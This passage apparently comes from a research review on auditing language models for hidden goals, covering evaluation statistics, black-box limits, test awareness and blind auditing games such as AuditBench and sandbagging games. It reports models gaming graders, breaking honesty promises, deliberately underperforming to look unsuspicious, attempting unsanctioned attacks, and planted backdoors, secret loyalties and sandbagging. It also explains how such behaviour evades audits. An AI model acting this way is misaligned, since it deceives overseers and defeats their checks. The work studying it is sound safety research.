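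### How many queries a rare behaviour takes

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share ε of conversations, independently each time. The chance that m conversations in a row are all clean is

(1 − ε)^m ≈ e^(−mε)

An auditor who wants to see at least one case with probability 1 − η therefore needs about

m = ln(1/η) / ε

queries. For a 95 per cent chance, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3.

| Frequency of the behaviour | Queries for a 95% chance of seeing it | Queries for a 99% chance |
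|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,996 | 4,606 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

Auditors can also use the formula in reverse. After m clean conversations, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of misbehaviour is below about 3/m. If 3,000 conversations are clean, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. A model that handles 10 million conversations a day could still misbehave in almost 10,000 of them.

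Asking 30,000 short questions costs little, but running 30,000 hour-long agent tasks one after another would take more than three years. An auditor with enough money can run many of them at once. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble the ones the model will have in use. Repeating one scenario 30,000 times measures the rate in that scenario but gives little evidence about the rate in others.

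### When tests differ from use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculated how wrong an auditor's estimate of expected harm in deployment can be when test inputs differ from those in deployment. In the analysis, a model behaves unsafely only when its input contains some trigger, and is otherwise indistinguishable from a safe model. The trigger appears in a share ε of test inputs and a larger share δ of deployment inputs. L is the difference in expected harm between inputs with and without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1.

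A passive auditor draws m inputs at random from the test distribution. Whatever method this auditor uses to turn the answers into an estimate, the expected error in the worse case (safe model or unsafe model) is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

With ε = 0.001, m = 100, δ = 0.2 and L = 1, this is 0.05 × 0.905, or about 0.045.

The error arises because an auditor who has seen nothing unusual must give the same estimate for a safe model and an unsafe one. In one example, the safe model has a deployment risk of 0, the unsafe one has a risk of 0.2, and a hundred test inputs miss the trigger about 90 per cent of the time. The auditor's best estimate is then about 0.095, and the expected error is also about 0.095 for either model. Srivastava's bound is correct but only about half this error. The bound shrinks with more queries, to about 0.0025 after 3,000.

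An adaptive auditor chooses each query in the light of earlier answers. Srivastava's bound for this auditor is

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

which for the same values is only about 0.0002. It is so much smaller because of how the proof works. Srivastava scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs, so that every query has the same small chance of hitting it, however cleverly the auditor chooses. But a trigger scattered at random is on average as rare in deployment as in tests, so the unsafe model is barely more dangerous than the safe one. The bound doesn't show that a trigger common in deployment could escape an adaptive auditor.

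Another of Srivastava's theorems does show this, but it depends on a secret key. The theorem assumes that certain functions are practically impossible to reverse without a key, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. The model misbehaves only if two parts of its input match according to such a function. Whoever deploys the model holds the key and can put a matching pair in every input. The auditor can't compute the function and has practically no chance of finding a pair, even with millions of queries. Somebody would probably have to build a trigger like this on purpose. If the trigger is instead a sign that no one is reviewing the work, an auditor might well think of it.

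These results also assume that the auditor never sees an input from deployment. In the worked example, an auditor who replayed 100 real conversations would miss the trigger only if none of them contained it, which has a probability of 0.8^100, or about 2 in 10 billion. Replaying a single triggering input would defeat even the cryptographic lock. A sample of real conversations may therefore be more useful to a black-box auditor than a much larger number of invented ones.

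Srivastava contrasts these limits with a result for white-box access. Here the auditor has a probe that reads from the model's internals whether the trigger is active. The probe's quality is

γ = sensitivity + specificity − 1

which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for a useless one. To estimate the deployment risk to within an error r, with a chance η of failing, it is enough to have

(18 / (γ²r²)) × ln(12/η)

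samples from deployment and as many from testing. The theorem assumes that γ is above zero. It also assumes that the auditor knows the probe's sensitivity and specificity, because the calculation uses them to correct for its mistakes.

Both assumptions can fail in practice. On the model organism that secretly promoted Bird Labs, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe had a γ of 0.92 with enterprise customers but zero with free-tier customers, where no number of samples would be enough. An auditor who measured the probe's accuracy on enterprise conversations and assumed it was the same everywhere could get a precise but wrong estimate.

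The white-box auditor's advantage in this theorem also comes largely from the deployment samples. For an error of 0.05 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula requires about 39,500 samples of each kind even with a perfect probe, though fewer may be enough in practice. An auditor who could directly grade the model's behaviour in real conversations would need no probe and only about 740 conversations for the same precision.

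### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Even an auditor who knew exactly what a model does in every tested situation could not deduce its goal from that alone. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring goals from behaviour. Researchers represent a goal as a reward function, which gives each state of the world a number, and look for reward functions that would make the observed behaviour the best choice.

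Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions qualify when the number of states is finite. The observed behaviour is optimal if, for every alternative action a,

(P − P_a)(I − βP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R is the list of rewards, one per state. P contains the probabilities of moving between states under the observed behaviour, and P_a contains the corresponding probabilities if the agent takes action a. I is the identity matrix, and β, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula requires that switching to a in any state, and then returning to the observed behaviour, never brings more reward.

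A reward function that is zero everywhere (R = 0) makes any behaviour optimal, because every action is equally good for an agent that doesn't care about anything. If two reward functions make the observed behaviour optimal, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. To pick one, Ng and Russell added preferences, such as small total rewards and a large margin between the observed actions and the alternatives. EEG researchers also add an assumption to pick one solution when they assume that the brain uses as little current as possible.

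The coding model from earlier sections shows why this matters. Suppose its reward is

u × accuracy + v × approval

and reviewers read every report and catch every falsehood. A true report then scores 1 for both accuracy and approval, and a false one scores 0 for both. Honest reports are best for any positive u and v, and also if u is zero and the model cares only about approval. More reviewed reports can't narrow this down. An unreviewed report can, because approval then no longer depends on the truth. If honesty takes some extra work, the model will still be honest only if u is large enough to outweigh the cost of that work.

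This calculation assumes that the model is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption. They divided an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and may do so badly. A coding model that usually writes honest reports but sometimes false ones could then be any of the following:

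- It wants accuracy and makes mistakes.
- It wants exactly the reports it writes, including the false ones, and is perfectly rational.
- It wants the opposite of everything it does and is perfectly bad at getting it.
- It wants nothing and follows fixed habits.

All four descriptions can match every action the model would take in every possible situation. To choose between them, the auditor has to assume something about how rational the model is.

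### Whether simplicity or shared training narrows the choice

Some of these descriptions are absurd, but an auditor probably can't rule them out by choosing the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given a program for the agent's behaviour, a few more lines are enough to define a reward for doing whatever the program does and a planner that follows that reward. The absurd descriptions are therefore almost as short as any description of the behaviour can be. The sensible one probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes.

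This result is less damaging for an auditor than it sounds, because descriptions that agree about every possible action also agree about whether the model will sabotage a task tomorrow. The auditor doesn't need to choose between them to predict this. The choice matters more to someone who wants to know the model's actual preferences. The auditor's usual problem is that two possible goals predict the same behaviour in the tests but different behaviour elsewhere. Simplicity does help somewhat here. The hypothesis "It wants whatever it did in the tests" makes no prediction about new cases, so an auditor can reasonably drop it in favour of one that does.

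Several simple hypotheses about a system's goal often fit the same behaviour, and the simplest may be wrong. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of a video-game agent that developers rewarded for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. Two simple goals, "get the coin" and "go right", both explained its behaviour until researchers moved the coin.

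Another reply is that auditors might infer a model's goals much as people infer one another's. People do this fairly well from small amounts of behaviour, partly because they share a biology and an upbringing and can assume that others are like them. Auditors might instead rely on what they know about how developers train models, which narrows the range of likely goals. A model rewarded in training for passing automated checks is more likely to have a goal related to those checks than one related to the price of copper.

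However, training can't favour accuracy over approval if both earn the same reward. Højmark and colleagues make this point about a model that pursues the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training. As long as the model predicts the grader correctly, it earns as much reward as a model that shares its developer's aims, so training doesn't push it towards those aims. An auditor can therefore use knowledge of the training to decide which goals to compare, but not to determine which of them the model has.

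### Models that recognise a test

Behaviour in tests is even weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. The activation studies in an earlier section suggested that Claude models often register this without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues collected further evidence in 2026, most of it about graders, and an outside auditor is in effect another grader.

On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two training checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 wrote about their graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. So in at least 7 per cent of transcripts, the action was aimed at the grader although the written reasoning didn't mention one. Both checkpoints came from a run that developed the model's capabilities without safety training. Anthropic also found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of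 sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

In one cited case, a version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An auditor who looked only at the score would have seen a believable result.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which another language model simulated the entire environment. GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. If the model recognised the simulation, it might have attacked more freely than it would in a real company's network, or held back to appear well behaved. The result shows that the model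 can produce such attacks, but it may do so at a different rate outside the simulation.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, expressed the problem as a theorem. It has three assumptions:

1. The auditor observes behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
2. The model's behaviour can depend on signals that are related to whether it is in a test.
3. At least two different hypotheses about the model's alignment predict the same behaviour throughout the test and different behaviour elsewhere.

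Under these assumptions, no test confined to that set of interactions can tell the two hypotheses apart. If each action in the test is equally probable under both hypotheses, then so is each possible set of results, and the results can't favour either one.

Critics could fairly object that the third assumption contains most of the conclusion. The theorem doesn't show that real models satisfy it. To show that one can, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, so that it complied perfectly when the prompt openly indicated an evaluation and less reliably when the prompt only implied one. Ordinary fine-tuning was enough, so such a model is easy to make, but the experiment doesn't show how often one arises by accident.

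The theorem is also about one fixed test. Santos-Grueiro imagines an agent crossing a grid with deadly lava. Blue guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in use they are present only half the time. An agent that takes a dangerous shortcut whenever the guardrails are missing will pass every test. Another 1,000 layouts of the same kind won't reveal this behaviour, but a few without guardrails would. Any given test will fail to distinguish some pair of hypotheses, but an auditor who has a particular pair in mind can often design a test that separates them.

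Santos-Grueiro also calculated how far behaviour in tests and behaviour in use can differ:

V ≤ √(2J)

V is the largest possible difference in the probability of any action between tests and real use. J is the amount of information, in nats, that the model's observations contain about whether it is in a test or in real use. If tests and real use are equally common and the model's best clue is right 55 per cent of the time, J is about 0.005 and V is at most about 0.1. If the clue is right 90 per cent of the time, V is at most about 0.86.

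So realistic tests only slightly limit how much a model can change its behaviour between tests and real use. Even if a clue distinguishes the two only slightly better than chance, an action that never appears in tests could appear in up to 10 per cent of real cases, a thousand times the 1 in 10,000 that an auditor might hope to rule out. Any difference between test prompts and real ones can serve as the clue, including an unusual subject or a neater style of writing, even if the model doesn't think of it as a sign of a test.

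### Setting two goals against each other

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to distinguish two goals that normally produce the same behaviour. They changed what a model believed its grader and its users wanted, then observed whose wishes it followed. A model that pursues the grader's approval should change its behaviour when its beliefs about what the grader rewards change.

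Their simplest tests concerned coding style, such as whether a Python program builds a list with an explicit loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. Neither is more correct. The method has four steps:

1. Generate about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that describe a world where graders prefer comprehensions, and a similar number in which users prefer loops. Then generate a second collection with the preferences reversed.
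2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each collection. The documents describe what graders and users prefer and never how AI models respond, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks.
4. Compare how often each copy uses comprehensions.

If r₁ is the rate of comprehensions in the copy that believes graders prefer them, and r₂ is the rate in the other copy, the result is

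gap = ln(r₁ / (1 − r₁)) − ln(r₂ / (1 − r₂))

A positive gap means the model's behaviour favours the grader, and a negative gap means it favours the users. The logarithms make results comparable between common and rare habits.

The documents must state that the users want the opposite of what the grader wants, so that a model doesn't infer one party's preferences from the other's. In early experiments, the team changed the models' beliefs about only one party at a time, and the models drew conclusions about the others. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and started using them. Without the contrast, a model whose goal is to help its users might likewise adopt the grader's style because it assumes that they share the grader's taste.

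An auditor with only an API might try to put the same beliefs in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues avoided this because the claims are often implausible and a capable model may recognise the conflict as a test. Some models did treat it as a test. One reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that choice, and GPT-5.5 wrote the code in the users' style.

To check the method against known answers, the team trained three model organisms from the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three.

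They then applied it to the o3 checkpoints. In one test, of honesty, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
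|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. An ordinary honesty test would have missed this, because the model would have kept its promise about nine times in ten if it believed honesty would be rewarded. The table also weakens the argument from shared training, since both checkpoints came from the same training run but one was far more sensitive to the grader. The tendency to side with the grader on coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, also rose during training, while gaps between other parties changed comparatively little.

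This is much better evidence about goals than a cheating rate, but it has limits. The results apply to the kinds of task tested and to checkpoints without safety training, not to the publicly released o3. The method doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another reason, such as avoiding retraining. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favours one party, and on some tasks the models rarely recalled the new beliefs. Most importantly for an auditor, somebody has to name the competing goals in advance. The method can show whether a coding model follows its reviewers or its users, but it won't reveal a loyalty nobody has thought to test.

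The team calculated the gap from behaviour alone, but they still needed more than an ordinary API because they had to fine-tune two copies of the model for every comparison, each on about 20 million tokens. An outsider can do this with an open model such as gpt-oss-120b, or with a closed one if the developer permits fine-tuning on large numbers of false documents. To compare stages of o3's training, the team also needed checkpoints that OpenAI has not released.

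### Whether auditors need to know the goal

Auditors can avoid some of this difficulty if they stop trying to infer a model's goals and try only to limit how often it does harm. Santos-Grueiro recommends reading behavioural tests in roughly this way, as limits on what a model does under specified conditions. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and trials can establish how often a drug causes bleeding without explaining why.

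Judging a model by its behaviour, without inferring its goals, has practical advantages. A company deciding whether to use a coding agent may care only that it falsifies fewer than 1 report in 10,000, and 30,000 reports from similar work, none of them falsified, would support that claim at 95 per cent confidence. The company can keep checking a sample of reports after it starts using the agent, so it need not rely on the original tests alone. A regulator can also write a maximum rate into a rule much more easily than a requirement that a model have good intentions.

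The weak point is the word "similar". Unlike aspirin in a clinical trial, a model may act differently because it is being tested. Even a model that can't recognise tests may behave differently when its tasks change, and deciding which changes matter requires some idea of what causes the behaviour. An upper bound on how often an act occurs is also of little use if doing it once is enough to cause harm, as with copying a company's private data to an outside server.

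A good audit result can lead a company to run a model under conditions the audit didn't cover. Suppose a company tests its coding agent for a year while reviewers read every report, and finds no falsehoods. Encouraged, it stops paying for reviewers. The agent now works unobserved. This is the one situation where a model whose goal is accuracy would behave differently from one whose goal is approval, and the audit has no data on it.

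## Blind audits of models whose hidden behaviour is known

Researchers can measure how often audits miss a hidden behaviour by planting one and seeing whether auditors find it. In an auditing game, a red team trains one or more models, and a blue team investigates them without knowing what the red team did. When time runs out, a referee or a classifier scores the blue team's answer against the truth. Like the microprocessor study, the game tests methods on a system that somebody already understands.

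The rules of an auditing game affect what its results can show. Some games include models with no hidden behaviour, because otherwise an auditor who flagged every model would always be right. Some blue teams only have to say which models have a hidden behaviour, while others have to name the behaviour or the motive behind it.

### One motive behind dozens of odd habits

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game, published in 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second network that imitates human ratings to score the chat model's answers but makes systematic errors. Marks and colleagues trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit such errors and conceal that it was doing so. The model put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions, among dozens of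 other habits. To win, an auditor had to name the common motive behind these habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams with different kinds of access audited a model, and three found its hidden motive. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) summarises the results as showing that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. Some interpretability tools made it possible to find the motive, but Anthropic later explained that they worked by helping auditors trace the model's odd habits to the training data that caused them.

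Later rounds with AI auditors show how much the training data mattered. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. It won 13 per cent of the time and tended to fix on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. These figures may be too high, because Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent. Without the training data, agents won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with interpretability tools. Natural language autoencoders later raised that rate, as described earlier.

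In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to a model's weights that makes the model describe behaviours it has learned. They tested it on an open copy of the Marks model with 52 planted habits. Over 100 general questions, the model's answers revealed 16 of the habits with the adapter and 2 without it. The answers never mentioned the goal of scoring well with reward models. In terms of the two senses of "goal" described earlier, the adapter uncovered part of the pattern but not the cause. An auditor might guess the cause from the 16 habits, but would need to test that guess separately.

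### 56 models and an AI investigator

People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and skilled auditors are scarce. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, a benchmark for an AI investigator, which can start afresh as often as needed. It contains 56 models based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours. The behaviours include flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, leaning towards Russia's interests when discussing policy, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

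The four versions differ in their training. Half the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations that demonstrate it, and half from invented documents that describe it. Each half was then split between two kinds of training against confessing, one more effective than the other.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses. A classifier counted the run as a success if any guess was right. There were 16 runs per model, and each overall percentage below is based on 896 runs.

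| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

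In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In prefilling, the investigator supplies the first words of the reply. All three work without access to the model's internals. The helper, another copy of Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results. Without the helper, the techniques did not improve the average, so the gain came from trying many different prompts, which the investigator rarely did on its own.

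The overall success rate of 58.0 per cent depends heavily on how the models learned their behaviour. On models trained on documents, text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs when the training against confession was weaker and 82.6 per cent when it was stronger. The four groups are the same size, so the overall figure implies an average of only about 31 per cent on the models trained on conversations. The difference probably arises because a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour tends to write similar ones when given raw text to continue. The tool may be recovering pieces of the training material, which would make it much less useful on a model whose behaviour nobody had written about.

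White-box tools also worked on some models but not others. Sheshadri and colleagues tried five: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, and the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were the model's last. With the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on document-trained models and left it at about 34 per cent on conversation-trained ones. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points in both groups. The hardest models were the conversation-trained ones with the stronger training, where the average across tools was 22.2 per cent and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

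Results for single behaviours varied even more than the averages. One document-trained model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws. Ordinary chat revealed this in 1 run out of 16. A sparse autoencoder raised the number to 8 by surfacing features for AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the investigator to ask about policy. No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic researchers, but user sampling, in which the model has to write the user's messages, succeeded with a helper in 14 or 15 runs out of 16, depending on how the model had been trained. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

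The introspection adapter scored 59 per cent on the same benchmark. Shenoy and colleagues compared this with 53 per cent for the next-best method, but AuditBench's current figure for text completion is 58.0, so the lead is small. Few auditors could prepare such an adapter, because the version tested on AuditBench used almost 600 models with known behaviours, all trained from the same starting model as the ones under audit. The adapter was also much weaker on behaviours that the starting model already had. In two such cases, the share of answers that revealed the behaviour fell from 22 to 8 per cent and from 26 to 10 per cent.

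### Evidence that the investigator didn't use

Some tools produced good evidence that didn't lead to a correct answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it. When it could prefill the model's response, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

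Other tools distracted investigators from better ideas. Petri's summaries came from a standard set of scenarios, largely about high-stakes sabotage. Investigators who read them questioned the model about a third as often as those with ordinary chat, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They identified the model that gives in to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for investigators with ordinary chat. But they identified the model that puts animal welfare first in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Steering towards honesty was worse, because it made models claim faults they didn't have.

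The third explanation is that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than thinking of the behaviour. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder surfaced a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was the right area, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tried an impossible problem. Black-box evidence could be misinterpreted too. Petri's summaries clearly described one model's growing enthusiasm, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

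An auditor who receives a list of active features from a developer may miss the decisive clue even if the list contains it. A researcher who grades the list already knowing the answer will overrate its usefulness, so a tool's score for surfacing evidence isn't a substitute for a blind test with an auditor.

### Models that hide what they can do

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so it can't measure how often auditors wrongly flag a model that has none. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included both kinds. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. In each of two games, the red team trained two models to do badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a kind of password, so that the researchers could prove the ability was there. Each game also had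 three models that didn't sandbag, for a total of ten models across both games.

The first game was a practice round with simple models. The blue team identified one of the two sandbagging models by reading transcripts, and became moderately suspicious of the other after trying different prompts. It did not accuse any of the models that weren't sandbagging.

In the second game, the red team made its sandbaggers imitate the mistakes of a real, weaker model and gave three of the five models harmless quirks meant to attract suspicion. The blue team had the weights from the start but could train the models only in the second phase. The first phase lasted 160 person-hours and the second lasted 80. The percentages in the table are the blue team's stated confidence that each model was sandbagging.

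| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, with a habit of double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, sometimes switched language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one model out of five correctly in the first phase and two in the second, when tossing a coin would have averaged two and a half. After the first phase, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Taylor and colleagues think the team exaggerated its confidence because the rules required it to be at least 90 per cent confident that a sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50 per cent confident that an innocent model was, but that doesn't explain why it misjudged which models were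 sandbagging.

Yew shows how much an auditor's expectations can matter. It was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team had the same Llama model as a trusted reference, but still found Yew's behaviour suspicious because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better.

During the game, reading transcripts and varying the prompts mostly misled the team. Random instructions, even Bible verses, sometimes improved the score of a model that wasn't sandbagging as much as that of one that was. Deception probes did better. Their scores were clearly raised on Cedar across many tests, more consistently than on any other model. But double negatives also raised the scores, and the team couldn't validate the probes well enough to trust them, so it ignored their results, which were the best evidence it had.

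Training on a single correct answer changed the team's mind about Cedar. One demonstration may be enough to bring out an ability a model already has, and Cedar's scores rose sharply. The method would probably have exposed Oak too, but the team didn't have time to try it. After the game, one demonstration raised Oak's score on the hacking test by about 35 points. Models with no hidden behaviour can also improve, which limits the method as a detector. Baobab, one such model, gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the team continued to suspect it.

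Several other methods were first tried only after everyone knew the answers. Probes trained specifically on sandbagging worked about as well as the deception probes. Sparse autoencoders surfaced some suspicious features, and adding noise to the activations gave ambiguous results. Taylor and colleagues don't consider any of this strong evidence that the blue team could have won. Shenoy and colleagues, who also knew which models were sandbagging, later tried an introspection adapter on the two sandbaggers. The models described some form of sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of answers, compared with 15.8 per cent for similar models that didn't sandbag. That is a Bayes factor of about 2.1 per answer, slightly weaker than the link between Broca's area and language.

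### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger's test was purely black-box. They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 to secretly serve one politician. The models encouraged users with extreme views to act on them, even violently, when doing so would benefit the politician, and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. The behaviour appeared in about 70 per cent of new conversations that met these conditions, and in at most 1 of 100 conversations per model about other politicians.

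The auditors got different amounts of information at each level. At the first level they knew only that a model might have a hidden objective, at the second that it might be secretly loyal to someone, and at the third what kind of conversation triggered the behaviour. At the fourth they knew which politician the model was loyal to but not the trigger. Lamerton and Roger tried five fixed techniques at each level, including direct questions, prefilled answers and user sampling.

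None of the techniques found anything at the first three levels. When the auditors knew the politician, the best result was 5 answers out of 30 (17 per cent), from questioning the middle-sized model directly. Most other combinations of technique and model scored at or near zero.

The samples are small, with 30 tries per technique for each model and level. By the method explained in the previous section, 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9.5 per cent. That limit assumes the tries were independent, but each set consisted of ten prompts with three answers apiece. If the three answers to a prompt nearly always agree, the evidence is closer to 0 out of 10, which is compatible with a rate of up to 26 per cent. Still, the result was the same across five techniques and three levels, so bad luck alone is unlikely to explain it. The 17 per cent figure is equally rough, with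 a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 7 to 34 per cent.

Petri's automated conversations did no better until the auditors knew both the politician and the trigger. Loyal behaviour then appeared in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations, depending on the model's size. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of conversations before this training. An auditor therefore needs a comparison to show that a loyalty is real, such as the same prompts with other politicians' names. In one such check on the middle-sized model, the fixed techniques succeeded 18 per cent of the time for the right politician and 4 to 8 per cent of the time for four others.

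In principle, an auditor could run this comparison on every plausible pair of beneficiary and trigger. With 200 politicians, 50 triggers and 20 conversations for each pair, that would take 200,000 conversations. It would still fail if the beneficiary were a company.

Inspecting the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each set of training data for how concerning they were.

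| Share of harmful conversations in the data | Conversations with the top rating | Of these, harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The counts are very small, and the monitor probably missed more than half of the harmful conversations in each sample. But an investigator needs only one clear example to know what to look for, and a real check would cover far more than 100 conversations. These conversations were also easier to spot because they encouraged violence. Data that taught a subtler preference might not stand out, and Lamerton and Roger cite work suggesting that attackers can make harmful data look innocuous.

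### Why the results seem to conflict

AuditBench's best tools were black-box, while black-box methods failed against the secret loyalty and did badly in the sandbagging game. This is partly because some AuditBench models flatter users or promote themselves in almost any conversation, so enough varied prompts will reveal the habit. The loyal models misbehaved only with a rare kind of user, and Cedar's wrong answers looked like those of a weaker model that wasn't sandbagging. AuditBench's scoring was also more lenient, since it allowed nine wrong guesses and included no models without a hidden behaviour.

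The white-box tools' poor results are weaker evidence against internal access than they may seem. The sparse autoencoder, the activation oracle and the logit lens read activations from 50 general questions about the model. A model that treats only Anthropic researchers differently may have nothing unusual in its activations when a stranger asks about its goals, just as the microprocessor recordings contained nothing about climbing past barrels. The investigator was also a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap between evidence and answers may narrow with more capable ones. AuditBench compared tools added to ordinary chat, and anyone who holds the weights can use all the black-box tools too, so its results give no reason to prefer less access.

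Some outside auditors can't use the tools that AuditBench calls black-box. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the investigator's basic chat as similar to what most APIs offer. Text completion and user sampling require control over the raw input, including the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, and many developers don't give customers that control. For an auditor with an ordinary API, the relevant figure is closer to 35.5 per cent than to 58.0 per cent.

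Access to the training data mattered more to the audits than whether auditors looked inside the model or only questioned it. The data was central to the wins in the Marks game, and it allowed auditors to find the secret loyalty when five kinds of questioning had failed. However, a red team had put both behaviours in the data.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble real ones

A goal that arises in ordinary training may not be traceable to particular training examples. Anthropic gives this possibility as a reason for wanting tools that work without the training data. If a coding model comes to seek its reviewer's approval because approval and accuracy always earned the same reward, every training example may look harmless.

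Planting a behaviour can also make it artificially easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training on one behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal activity. A goal that developed over months of varied training might be more diffuse. In other cases, a planted behaviour can be harder to find than one that developed naturally. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbaggers to underperform without needing to reason about it first. A model that worked out for itself that it should underperform might write down its reasons, where a monitor could read them, but it might also adapt when auditors tried to draw the ability out.

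Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tested how much the training method matters. They retrained 80 published models, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car, using the same rule but a different method. The published versions had lost some of their general ability to hold a conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original model's. Retraining restored much of that ability and much of the reasoning's resemblance to the original. The logit lens improved most at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a second set of 19 models, it again worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement).

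A tool can look weak because the test model is damaged. It can also look strong because some training methods leave obvious traces in the activations. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model organism still resembles the model it came from, as well as checking that it shows the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues had to retrain many of their first models and rerun the experiments because a mistake in the training data had made those models write imaginary replies from the user.

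AuditBench's percentages are a poor forecast of how often a real audit would succeed, because no one knows whether they are too high or too low for goals that arise on their own. Its comparisons are more useful when they hold across all four kinds of training, but few do.

### Audits of real models in 2026

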